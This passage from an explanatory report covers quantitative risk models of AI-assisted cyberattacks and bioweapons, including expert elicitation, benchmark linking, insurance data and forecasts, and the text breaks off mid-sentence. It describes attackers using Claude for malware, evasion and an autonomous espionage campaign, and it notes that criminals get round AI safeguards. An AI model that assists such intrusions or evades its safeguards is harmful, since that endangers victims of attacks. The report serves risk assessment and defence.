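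The estimated number of attempts also depends on the assumed probability of success. The team arrived at 350 and 400 attempts by assuming that 10% of attacks succeed technically. With its final value of 6.4%, the same reasoning gives about 550 and 625. Public records mostly show successful attacks, so they are better evidence for the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate than for either number alone. An analyst who raises the success rate in the baseline should usually lower the number of attempts, or the risk model will predict more victims than the records contain.

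### From a benchmark score to the hardest task

The team examined two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to grade the answers. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the team measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank them in four different ways, merged the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

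Each factor in the risk model depends on one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench informs the number of groups, the attempts per group and the early steps of the break-in. Cybench informs the spread between machines, the encryption, the chance that the victim pays, the ransom and the recovery cost. Some of these pairings are weak. The team acknowledges that neither benchmark tests anything like ransom negotiation. It used Cybench for this because the puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption may strengthen the criminals' position.

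The experts need to know the hardest task an AI system can solve, but published results usually give only a percentage or a list of solved tasks. On BountyBench, the best system the team knew of in October 2025 was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which had detected five of 47 flaws. Those five were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the difficulty ranking, which add up to 113. Positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including position 15 would bring the total to 120, so the team treated Codex as able to solve tasks 1 to 14.

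Codex had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, plus three that were much harder. The rule treats its scattered successes as if they followed the order of difficulty, and nobody knows which pattern would help a real attacker more. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and note that Codex had three tries at each task, which makes it look slightly better, and that the leaderboard lacked newer systems, which makes AI in general look worse.

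Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks. The twentieth in order of difficulty took the fastest human team 45 minutes. But the human experts had rated only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest of these below that level was an 11-minute task, so the researchers used the experts' answers for that task. A system could therefore improve considerably without changing the human estimate used in the calculations, until it reached the next task the experts had rated.

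### The pilot study

SaferAI had first tried the approach on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and then steals data or money. They asked experts only about the malware. In another study, professional forecasters had estimated that without AI, the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware 25% of the time.

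At a two-hour online workshop, experts saw five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's probability of success if that task were the hardest the AI system could solve, assuming that the group could get around any safeguards. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

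The experts put the probability at 30% to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. Several thought the last two tasks were much harder than the others, and that an AI able to solve them would help an attacker much more. The team fitted a smooth curve to the answers, giving less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed more.

The curve is based on very few people's estimates. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues also excluded two experts' responses after discussions confirmed that those experts had misunderstood the question. Fifteen minutes per task is little time to judge how a competition puzzle relates to criminal malware, which may partly explain the wide final range.

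### Nine experts and fifty estimates

For the ransomware model, the experts worked in their own time over a longer period. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and gave a reason for every one. To keep the number to 50, the team left out any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. After a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, the experts went through all the estimates again.

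When estimating the number of groups, some experts argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an AI system that writes better code doesn't help with that. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Most expected an AI that could solve only the easier tasks to help little with breaking in, and one that could exploit real flaws to help much more. Extortion was among the most disputed of the steps whose probability they estimated, because they were unsure whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

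Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI's assumed capability increased, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so two experts who both expect a large effect on a step that starts at 80% will give similar answers. The number of groups has no such limit, so one expert could expect 15 and the other 100. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts understand the steps of an attack better than the number of attackers.

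Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts were less certain when their answers were unusual. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the stated range and the distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were still very confident when their answers were far from the average. The test measures consistency and not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

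One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of capability, which implies a flat linking function, meaning that the benchmark score has no effect on that factor. The expert may have believed this or may just have been tired.

### Turning estimates into a distribution of losses

The team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answer. For probabilities it used beta distributions, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities it used a PERT distribution, a related curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

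(a + 4m + b) / 6

Multiplying most likely values, as in the $102 million baseline, can understate the expected loss when the upper tails are long. For example, if the lowest number of groups is 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 40, the mean is 13.5.

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each factor and multiplies the values together, many thousands of times. In each round it picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, because some experts are more pessimistic than others about every factor. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups and a 5% chance of success, and another expects 30 groups and 15%. With one attempt per group, their forecasts are 0.5 and 4.5 successful attacks, an average of 2.5. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give 20 groups at 10%, or only two successful attacks.

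The resulting distributions are very wide. Based on estimates from language models for October 2025 capabilities, the most likely loss from ransomware against small enterprises was about $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $9 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope it will become possible to say, for example, with 90% confidence that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion once an AI system passes a certain score. A regulator could then set a limit in dollars. But with a distribution this wide, whether this level of AI passes depends on how the regulator words the limit. It would pass easily if the most likely loss had to stay under $1 billion, but fail if the regulator required 95% confidence that the loss stays under that amount.

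Much of the spread is unrelated to AI, since even estimates of the baseline number of groups range from 1 to 40. The ratio of the loss with AI to the loss without it should be more reliable than either loss, because an error in the number of groups affects both. That advantage disappears if estimators change their baseline while estimating the effect of AI, as some of the language models did.

### Language models as estimators

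Asking human experts about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team consulted them only on ransomware against small enterprises. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced every estimate of AI's effect, answering as five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One cybersecurity expert checked all these estimates for implausible values. This may catch gross errors, but a reviewer who sees a finished number can easily accept it. The team mentions this bias when discussing its baseline reviews.

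Human experts and language models both estimated the small-enterprise scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. The experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total loss than the models' did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

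Moderate differences are enough to produce such a gap. If the language models' figures for groups, attempts and damage were each 55% lower than the human ones, their total would be 11 times lower even with identical probabilities. The two sets of estimates also assumed somewhat different AIs. For October 2025 capabilities, the human estimates assumed an AI that could solve the 11-minute Cybench task. The language models had rated ten tasks, and their estimates assumed an AI that could solve a 43-minute one. Their estimates were therefore lower even though they assumed a more capable AI.

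They also sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too. They may have based their estimates on how relevant each task looked to the step in question. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which could have encouraged them to give estimates that rose steadily with task difficulty.

Agreement with nine experts does not establish accuracy, because language models were trained on much of the same public material about cybercrime that the experts have read, and both may make the same mistakes. The five simulated specialists also disagreed with one another less than the nine real ones did, but this may be only because one language model generated all five sets of answers.

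### Results across the nine scenarios

At October 2025 AI capabilities, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The rationale generated by the language models was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about recipients. Expected losses were much higher still when AI was assumed to solve every benchmark task. There was no clear pattern by attacker skill, so the results do not indicate that AI mostly helps either beginners or experts.

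The two exceptions were espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against large enterprises, where the expected loss fell. One reason given in the language models' answers was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that an artefact also contributed to the fall. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, and the language models tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

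Suppose the baseline number of groups runs from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, and an estimator who expects AI to help slightly answers 5 to 20 with a most likely value of 11. The most likely value rises, but the mean falls from 13.5 to 11.5, so the simulation would show AI reducing the number of attackers. The same effect lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, so the estimated increases in those scenarios are probably too small.

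Because the factors multiply, the team used the logarithm of each factor's increase to calculate its share of the uplift. If the number of groups doubled and the chance of success rose by half, the increase in groups would account for 63% of the uplift and the higher chance of success for 37%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The language models predicted that police detection and the work of running an operation would limit the number of attempts.

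No single factor explained most of the uncertainty either. A perfect count of ransomware groups, for example, would still leave the total loss very uncertain. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and offers them as a starting point for criticism.

### Small errors in many steps

Suppose an attack has five steps and experts put the chance of success at each at 0.6, when the true value is 0.5. An error of that size would be hard to notice in any one answer. But the overall chance of success is 0.078 instead of 0.031, so the estimate is too high by a factor of

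(0.6 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 2.5

If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are also 20% too high, the expected loss is too high by a factor of 4.3.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the five probabilities is typically off by a factor of 1.2, but some are too high and others too low, the product is typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. The error reaches the full factor of 2.5 when one mistaken belief pushes every answer in the same direction, for example the belief that skill at competition puzzles carries over easily to real networks. Nine experts who read the same task descriptions could easily share such a belief.

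Splitting a step in two gives the experts narrower questions, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the product then includes one more estimate that a shared mistake can distort.

### Estimating the total directly

Experts could instead look at everything known about an AI system and estimate the yearly damage in a single step. Critics of the step-by-step approach have argued that this would be more accurate.

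Their main reason is that a product of fixed factors leaves out effects that could change the result several-fold. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will launch more. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, and criminals may invent attacks that no scenario includes. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this, at least roughly, and use information about an AI system that two benchmark scores don't capture.

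Critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions. Experts may give similar answers on every step and still disagree about the total, because they reject the structure the organisers chose to connect the steps. A calculation that uses only the narrow answers hides this disagreement.

One argument for step-by-step estimates is that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. If asked to estimate total damage, one expert may picture small ransomware groups and another a state attack on a power grid. Their answers will then differ both because they disagree about the facts and because they interpret the question differently. Some older research in other fields also found that breaking a question into parts improves estimates, though this may not hold for cyberattacks. A single total also doesn't show which step of an attack a defender should make harder.

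The two positions differ mainly on where the largest errors lie. Narrow questions help if experts misjudge individual steps, but they will not correct errors that come from leaving out how criminals and companies react. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would give some evidence about which errors are larger. If the step-by-step product came to $300 million and the experts' direct answers centred on $150 million, the organisers could ask what accounts for the difference. An answer such as "companies would improve their backups" would give them something to add to the risk model, but they would need a record of actual losses to tell which number is right.

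### Linked factors and fixed defences

The structure allows for some links between steps, because experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and the benchmark score affects many steps at once. But it does not let the number of groups, the attempts and the damage affect one another.

Suppose AI help doubles the chance of success in the ransomware baseline to 12.8%. The loss in the risk model then doubles to about $204 million. Each attempt brings in twice as much money on average, so groups might hire more people and make 300 attempts a year instead of 200. That would raise the loss to three times the baseline. But the easiest victims might run out, and the success rate would fall as groups moved on to better-protected firms.

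Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay as they were before AI, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for the first months after a new system appears, but less so over several years. If small firms patched their software sooner and an attacker's chance of breaking in fell from 60% to 40%, the baseline loss would drop by a third, to about $68 million. That would cancel a 50% increase from AI help.

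The team also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, arguing that determined criminals can currently get round most safeguards. If safeguards stopped half the groups from using the system, and AI help doubled the losses caused by the rest, the expected total would be about $153 million instead of $204 million. Multiplying the uplift by the probability of access would correct for this, and the team suggests adding that factor as safeguards improve.

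Multiplying a baseline by an uplift doesn't work for attacks that don't yet happen. Amateurs do not currently sabotage uranium plants, for example, so the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any uplift leaves it at zero. An analyst would have to estimate the new number of attacks from scratch, which the team treats as a separate problem that its method does not solve.

### A new score and a wrong curve

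When there is a new benchmark result, the analyst reads the new factors off the experts' curves and runs the simulation again. With the pilot's curve, an AI that improved from the early 2025 level to solving the hardest tasks would raise the chance of successful malware from about 33% to about 50%, near the middle of the experts' range. This kind of update, which statisticians call conditioning, uses new information about the AI system but doesn't test whether the curve is right.

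To learn about the curve, the analyst needs evidence that is more probable under one curve than another. Suppose half the experts think the curve is steep and half think it is flatter.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Steep curve | Flat curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| Very hard | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A new system's score is equally probable under either curve, so it leaves the probability of each curve at 50%. Suppose investigators then obtain complete records of 20 attempts to create malware with an AI that solves the very hard tasks, and eight of the attempts succeeded. That result is about five times as probable under the flat curve as under the steep one. It raises the probability of the flat curve to about 84% and lowers the estimated success rate for this AI from 50% to about 43%.

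The estimate for the moderate AI also falls, from 33% to about 31%, although nobody has tested it again.

SaferAI's network calculates only from benchmark scores to losses. Murray and colleagues note that it cannot be used to calculate, for example, how likely one step is to have succeeded given that another did. It also gives every expert the same weight. Each expert's answers amount to a set of curves, which could be compared with observed outcomes. The simulation could then draw more often from the experts whose curves had predicted those outcomes well. With only nine experts, though, all of them might be wrong, in which case reweighting would not help.

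Total losses would be poor evidence for this purpose, because many combinations of factors could produce the same total. The analyst needs results for individual steps, including failed attempts. But criminals publish little about their work, and most of what they publish concerns successful attacks.

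## Cyberattacks: comparing the models with observed misuse and losses

When SaferAI published its nine cyberattack models in late 2025, it had not checked any of them against records of real incidents. Little had changed by September 2026. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, report that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to test AI risk models against outcomes, and that poor data make this difficult even for cyberattacks. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. Public registers of software flaws typically don't record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources have confirmed it.

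Partial checks are still possible, because AI companies see some of what attackers ask for and insurers see some of what victims lose.

### Anthropic's record of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that SaferAI also used. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

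| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Spreading through a network | 6.5% |

Most attackers wanted help with preparation, and only 54 accounts used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. Anthropic rated accounts on a 100-point risk scale that combines the attacker's intent and skill, the AI's potential contribution and the actual or possible harm. Those 54 accounts scored an average of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

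Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers are becoming more dangerous but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The percentages also don't show whether there are more attackers, since the share of risky accounts could grow while the total fell. The risk score is only an indicator, and nobody has measured how many dollars of damage a score of 56 corresponds to.

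The sample is also not random, because the researchers kept only the accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. If accounts used to spread through networks were three times as likely as others to end up in the sample, they would make up about 2% of all malicious accounts, not the 6.5% found in the sample. If they were half as likely, because skilled attackers hide better, they would make up about 12%.

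### Matching observed use to the steps of an attack

Because SaferAI and Anthropic used the same catalogue, an analyst can compare their work step by step. But SaferAI's ransomware model has no separate probabilities for the steps where Claude was most commonly used. It assumes that attackers always succeed in preparing their tools, and it has no separate step for evading defences. Murray and colleagues allow for better malware or disguises by raising the chances of success at later steps. An analyst who learns that 560 accounts sought help with malware would therefore have to decide, without a figure from the account data, how much to raise an attacker's chance of running malicious code on a victim's machine.

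In SaferAI's nine models, AI gives some of its largest increases in success at the "impact" stage, late in an attack, when attackers encrypt files or sabotage equipment, but only 2.8% of Anthropic's observations concern that stage. This apparent disagreement may mean that the models overstate AI's help there, but attackers may also reach the impact stage far less often than earlier ones. In SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small enterprises, only about 18 of every 100 attempts get as far as trying to spread to other machines, so requests for help with late steps would be fairly rare even if attackers wanted equal help with every step.

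How often people misuse a model also differs from uplift, which is how much the model adds to what they could do without it. A skilled criminal may ask Claude to write malware every day and save only an hour each time, while a beginner who asks once may break into a network they couldn't have breached alone.

A provider like Anthropic can see a request for malicious code but usually can't see whether the code later worked on a hospital's computers. Its records also omit attackers it fails to detect and those who use other companies' systems or run an AI on their own machines. The victim may know the loss but not whether the attacker used AI. Estimating a success rate would require matching the provider's and victims' records of the same attacks, including the failed ones.

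One exception was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and let it scan networks, exploit a flaw in a web server, steal passwords and keys, and move through a victim's systems. Humans set the direction and carried out the final download of data. The campaign compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 of the catalogued techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to how the attackers had Claude chain the techniques together, which the ATT&CK catalogue has no category for.

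This case is relevant to SaferAI's assumption about how many attacks each group can attempt. Language models produced most of the estimates, and those estimates treated the work of running an operation as a limit on that number. If an AI system can do much of that work by itself, the limit may be higher than estimated. One campaign isn't enough to determine how much higher, but it is a good reason to ask the experts about that parameter again.

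### Breach reports and insurance claims

The 2026 edition of telecoms company Verizon's yearly analysis of security breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it cannot show the effects of AI systems released since then. According to Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a leak of login details or an infection with password-stealing software in the year before the attack. This may justify giving stolen passwords more weight in ransomware models. To know how much more, an analyst would also need the share of companies that had such leaks or infections but were not attacked.

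Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the data that Anthropic had used for its own mapping, so an analyst who treated AI misuse in the two reports as independent evidence would count some of the same accounts twice.

Resilience is a commercial insurer that also advises its clients on security, so it has an interest in how companies see these risks. It reports no losses in the first half of 2026 from "AI-specific attack vectors", such as malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, attacks on AI models themselves, and the misuse of AI agents. A fraudulent email written by AI would count as social engineering, the category for attacks that deceive people. In its summary of the findings, *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), Resilience writes that AI has "not yet, directly" caused losses but has made older attacks more convincing.

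In one of its cases, the chief financial officer of a small financial firm joined an audio meeting in which AI-generated voices imitated the chief executive and a well-known lawyer. The fake chief executive ordered a transfer, and the officer sent the money. Resilience recovered all of it through the bank. AI was essential to this fraud, but the classification would put the case under social engineering, and the stolen sum would not appear as a loss.

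The claims also don't establish that AI made social engineering more costly. Resilience emphasises that phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud rose from 17.7% of losses in early 2024 to 85.3% in early 2026. A share can rise because other losses fall. Resilience also publishes the number of claims per 100 policies, the share of claims that led to a loss and the average size of those losses. For the first half of 2026, multiplying them gives

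45.9 × 0.034 × $470,000 ≈ $730,000 per 100 policies

The same calculation for each half-year gives a rough estimate of the dollar amounts.

| Half-year | Loss per 100 policies | Share from social engineering | Social-engineering loss per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $2.64 million | 17.7% | $0.47 million |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.52 million | 41.3% | $1.04 million |
| First half of 2025 | $1.93 million | 46.9% | $0.90 million |
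| Second half of 2025 | $1.22 million | 75.2% | $0.92 million |
| First half of 2026 | $0.73 million | 85.3% | $0.63 million |

The share grew almost fivefold over the two years, but the dollar amount grew by only about a third and has fallen since late 2024. The share rose mainly because attacks on clients' suppliers fell from 81.5% of losses in early 2024 to 2.3% in early 2026. Resilience attributes that fall to the absence of a widespread event. The latest dollar figures will rise as recent claims develop.

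These data are a poor match for SaferAI's small-enterprise scenario. Resilience's clients average about $2 billion in yearly revenue, whereas the firms in the scenario have $10 million to $50 million. Insured companies may also have better defences than uninsured ones.

Insurance claims can still show that a model's structure is wrong. SaferAI's ransomware scenario requires attackers to encrypt the victim's files, but attackers increasingly skip that step. Extortion based only on stolen data rose from 49% of Resilience's extortion claims in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. Removing the encryption step would raise the model's baseline chance of success from 6.4% to 8%. The loss per attack would also change, since a victim with working computers has less to repair. Murray and colleagues had noticed the same shift in one ransomware group and expected that they would need to replace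 their models regularly.

By contrast, the insurer Chubb reports in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that the frequency of incidents levelled off in several countries in 2025, while the average cost of an American data breach reached a record of more than $10.2 million. Chubb credits AI-driven detection and improved resilience for the steadier frequency. If that is right, AI-driven defences were reducing the number of successful attacks, an effect that SaferAI's models leave out.

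### Testing a predicted tripling of losses

Suppose a risk model predicts that AI will triple the yearly losses from one kind of attack, from $100 million to $300 million. An analyst gives even odds to this prediction and to no change. A year later, reported losses are $150 million.

Losses vary from year to year for many reasons. Assume that in about two years out of three they fall within a factor of 1.65 of their long-run level. If the variation follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood of the observed loss under each prediction is proportional to

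exp(−(ln(observed loss) − ln(predicted loss))² / (2 × 0.5²))

Taken at face value, reported losses of $150 million are about twice as probable if nothing changed as they are after a tripling, so the probability of a tripling falls from 50% to 35%. But insurers and victims often need months to work out what an attack cost. If 40% of the losses have not been reported yet, the true figure is $250 million, and the probability of a tripling rises instead.

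Companies may also have improved their defences during the year. If those improvements prevented a third of all losses, the predicted losses would be $67 million without an AI effect and $200 million with one.

| Assumption | Loss used in the test | Predicted without AI effect | Predicted with AI effect | Probability of AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reports, unchanged defences | $150 million | $100 million | $300 million | 35% |
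| 40% of losses still unreported | $250 million | $100 million | $300 million | 83% |
| 40% unreported, and defences cut losses by a third | $250 million | $67 million | $200 million | 97% |

The same report of $150 million can therefore count against the risk model or strongly in its favour. An analyst can estimate the delay from how much earlier years' totals grew after they were first published. The effect of defences is harder to estimate. Resilience reports that the share of clients who say they have backups that attackers can't alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year, but estimating the percentage of losses prevented from that would require another linking function.

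Even with complete reports and unchanged defences, an analyst who chose the closer prediction would be wrong about 14% of the time. The $100 million baseline is also uncertain. If it came from a single earlier year with the same natural variation, the error rate would be about 22%. Averaging over several years would reduce the error, but the AI systems and the defences would change in the meantime.

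Real losses may vary more than this example assumes. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, points out that one attack can hit many organisations at once, so insurers' losses accumulate. A single attack on a widely used supplier could triple a year's losses without any help from AI. Resilience's loss per 100 policies fell by more than half between early 2024 and late 2025, while AI systems became much better at hacking. This fall doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because losses from suppliers changed so much over the same period.

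A model's predictions can also be too wide for observed losses to show whether AI had an effect. For ransomware against small enterprises, SaferAI's 90% range ran from $9 million to $1.75 billion. If the predictions with and without AI were both that wide, and their central values differed only by a factor of three, an observed loss of $150 million would fall within both ranges and be almost equally probable under either prediction.

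A prediction about the ratio of losses before and after attackers began using AI would be easier to test, because errors in the estimated number of criminal groups would largely cancel out. Comparing these losses with those from a similar type of attack that gains little from AI might also help, since reporting delays and some changes in defence would affect both types.

### When a benchmark reaches its maximum

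A risk model that passed such a test would still need a working indicator to estimate the risk from the next AI system. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because AI systems were far from solving all their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55% by that October. At the pace of the last two results, a system would solve every Cybench puzzle by about the summer of 2026, though BountyBench was much harder.

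More capable systems have appeared since October 2025, so scores from that month are a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains on either benchmark. For example, Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system announced in 2026, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A linking function stops at the hardest task the experts considered. Suppose their curve gives attackers a 50% chance of completing a certain step with an AI that solves every task. A system that barely manages the last task and one that solves it in seconds would both get the value 50%. For the stronger system the true chance might be 65%. If the same thing happened at three steps, the estimated chance of completing all three would be too low by a factor of

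(0.65 / 0.5)³ ≈ 2.2

The full score shows only that the system's capability is at or above a certain level. If the curve is otherwise right and would keep rising, the estimate is a lower limit. The experts also had the least evidence for the top of the curve, because they were judging AI systems that did not exist yet.

Analysts could extend the curve by assumption or switch to a harder benchmark. A new benchmark requires a new linking function, and collecting the experts' estimates for a single scenario took SaferAI about eight weeks and cost around $10,000. Any observed pairs of old scores and real outcomes would also lose their value unless somebody ran the new benchmark on the older AI systems. Analysts could then use those systems' scores on both benchmarks to carry over what they had learned.

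### Simulated networks

Simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, are one candidate for a harder indicator. An AI system in a range must find its own way through connected machines, which is closer to a real attack than solving separate puzzles is. Jackson and colleagues welcome the ranges of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, as a move towards realistic evaluation. SaferAI is working on adding ranges to the benchmarks in its risk models.

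A cyber range can test several steps of a risk model together, so experts don't have to guess how skill at separate puzzles combines over a long attack. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, attackers who get into a network complete every step from running malicious code to gathering data about 17% of the time. If an AI system completed the same steps in six of ten attempts on a similar simulated network, an analyst would have good reason to ask whether the risk model's estimates for attackers with AI help were too low.

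The result would still have a transfer error. A range with fixed defences leaves out the security staff who might notice an intruder and shut down the machines. A real attack may last for weeks while both sides respond to each other, and Jackson and colleagues consider this interaction hard to model. The AI also works alone in such a test, whereas the risk model describes a criminal group that uses AI and can step in when the AI gets stuck.

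Even a perfect simulation would measure only how likely an attack is to succeed, not how many groups want to attack, how many attempts they make or what share of victims pay.

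## Biological weapons: expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

Nobody has a record of deliberately caused epidemics comparable to the data that let insurers estimate roughly what cybercrime costs in a year. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, since twenty years without a deliberately caused epidemic would rule out, at the 95% level, only annual risks above about 14%. Researchers have therefore turned to expert forecasts and to experiments that measure how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

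### Forecasts that depend on a test result

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

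The institute then asked how this estimate would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if that happened in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants did not expect it until after 2030. But in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team.

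The study's best-known finding about safeguards comes from a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 0.4% applies only to this scenario and doesn't indicate how much safeguards would reduce the 1.5% risk in the virology-test scenario.

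### What a conditional forecast commits someone to

An expert who gives both 0.3% and 1.5% has stated an update before the evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule,

P(result | epidemic) / P(result) = P(epidemic | result) / P(epidemic) = 1.5 / 0.3 = 5

The expert's forecast implies that AI would be five times as likely to pass the test in a future with an epidemic as it is overall. Test scores don't normally come with a likelihood of this kind, and a conditional forecast is one way to get it.

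The two numbers also have to fit the expert's view of how probable the test result is:

0.3% = P(result) × 1.5% + (1 − P(result)) × risk without the result

An expert who gave the result a 5% chance would have to put the risk if it did not occur at about 0.24%. A chance above 20% would be inconsistent with the other estimates, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3% overall risk. Each expert's own answers should satisfy this equation, but group medians need not.

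o3's passing the test would put the risk at 1.5% only if the experts had learned nothing beyond what the question described. But they also learned that the result had come years earlier than most of them expected, which could mean that AI is improving faster than they thought or that the test is easier than it looks.

Suppose an expert thought that any AI able to match the virologists had an 80% chance of also being able to guide beginners through practical work. The expert puts the annual risk at 1.8% if the AI can guide beginners and 0.3% if it can't, for a weighted average of 1.5%. Later evidence convinces the expert that the first AI to match the virologists has only a 20% chance of being able to guide beginners. The expert's estimate should then fall to 0.6%, which doesn't contradict the original forecast.

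People may also think harder about a real event than about one of 13 hypothetical ones. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again to see whether they had changed their estimates as they said they would.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the institute. It covered 77 forecasters, first questioned after August 2025, when the virology result was already public. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was broader and included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. This is far below 1.5%, but the panel was different, so the comparison is only indirect evidence and doesn't measure how any individual's view changed.

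### The laboratory trial

An AI system can answer questions about virology experiments without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by watching others and find hard to write down. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles, and that experiments with people are probably needed to answer the sceptics.

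Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that someone could overcome a similar obstacle in chemistry, but not how many people fail to do so.

Before 2026, most published studies of uplift in biology had tested planning or finding information, and the few in real laboratories were short or had at most ten participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have access to both AI and the internet (77 people) or to the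 internet alone (76).

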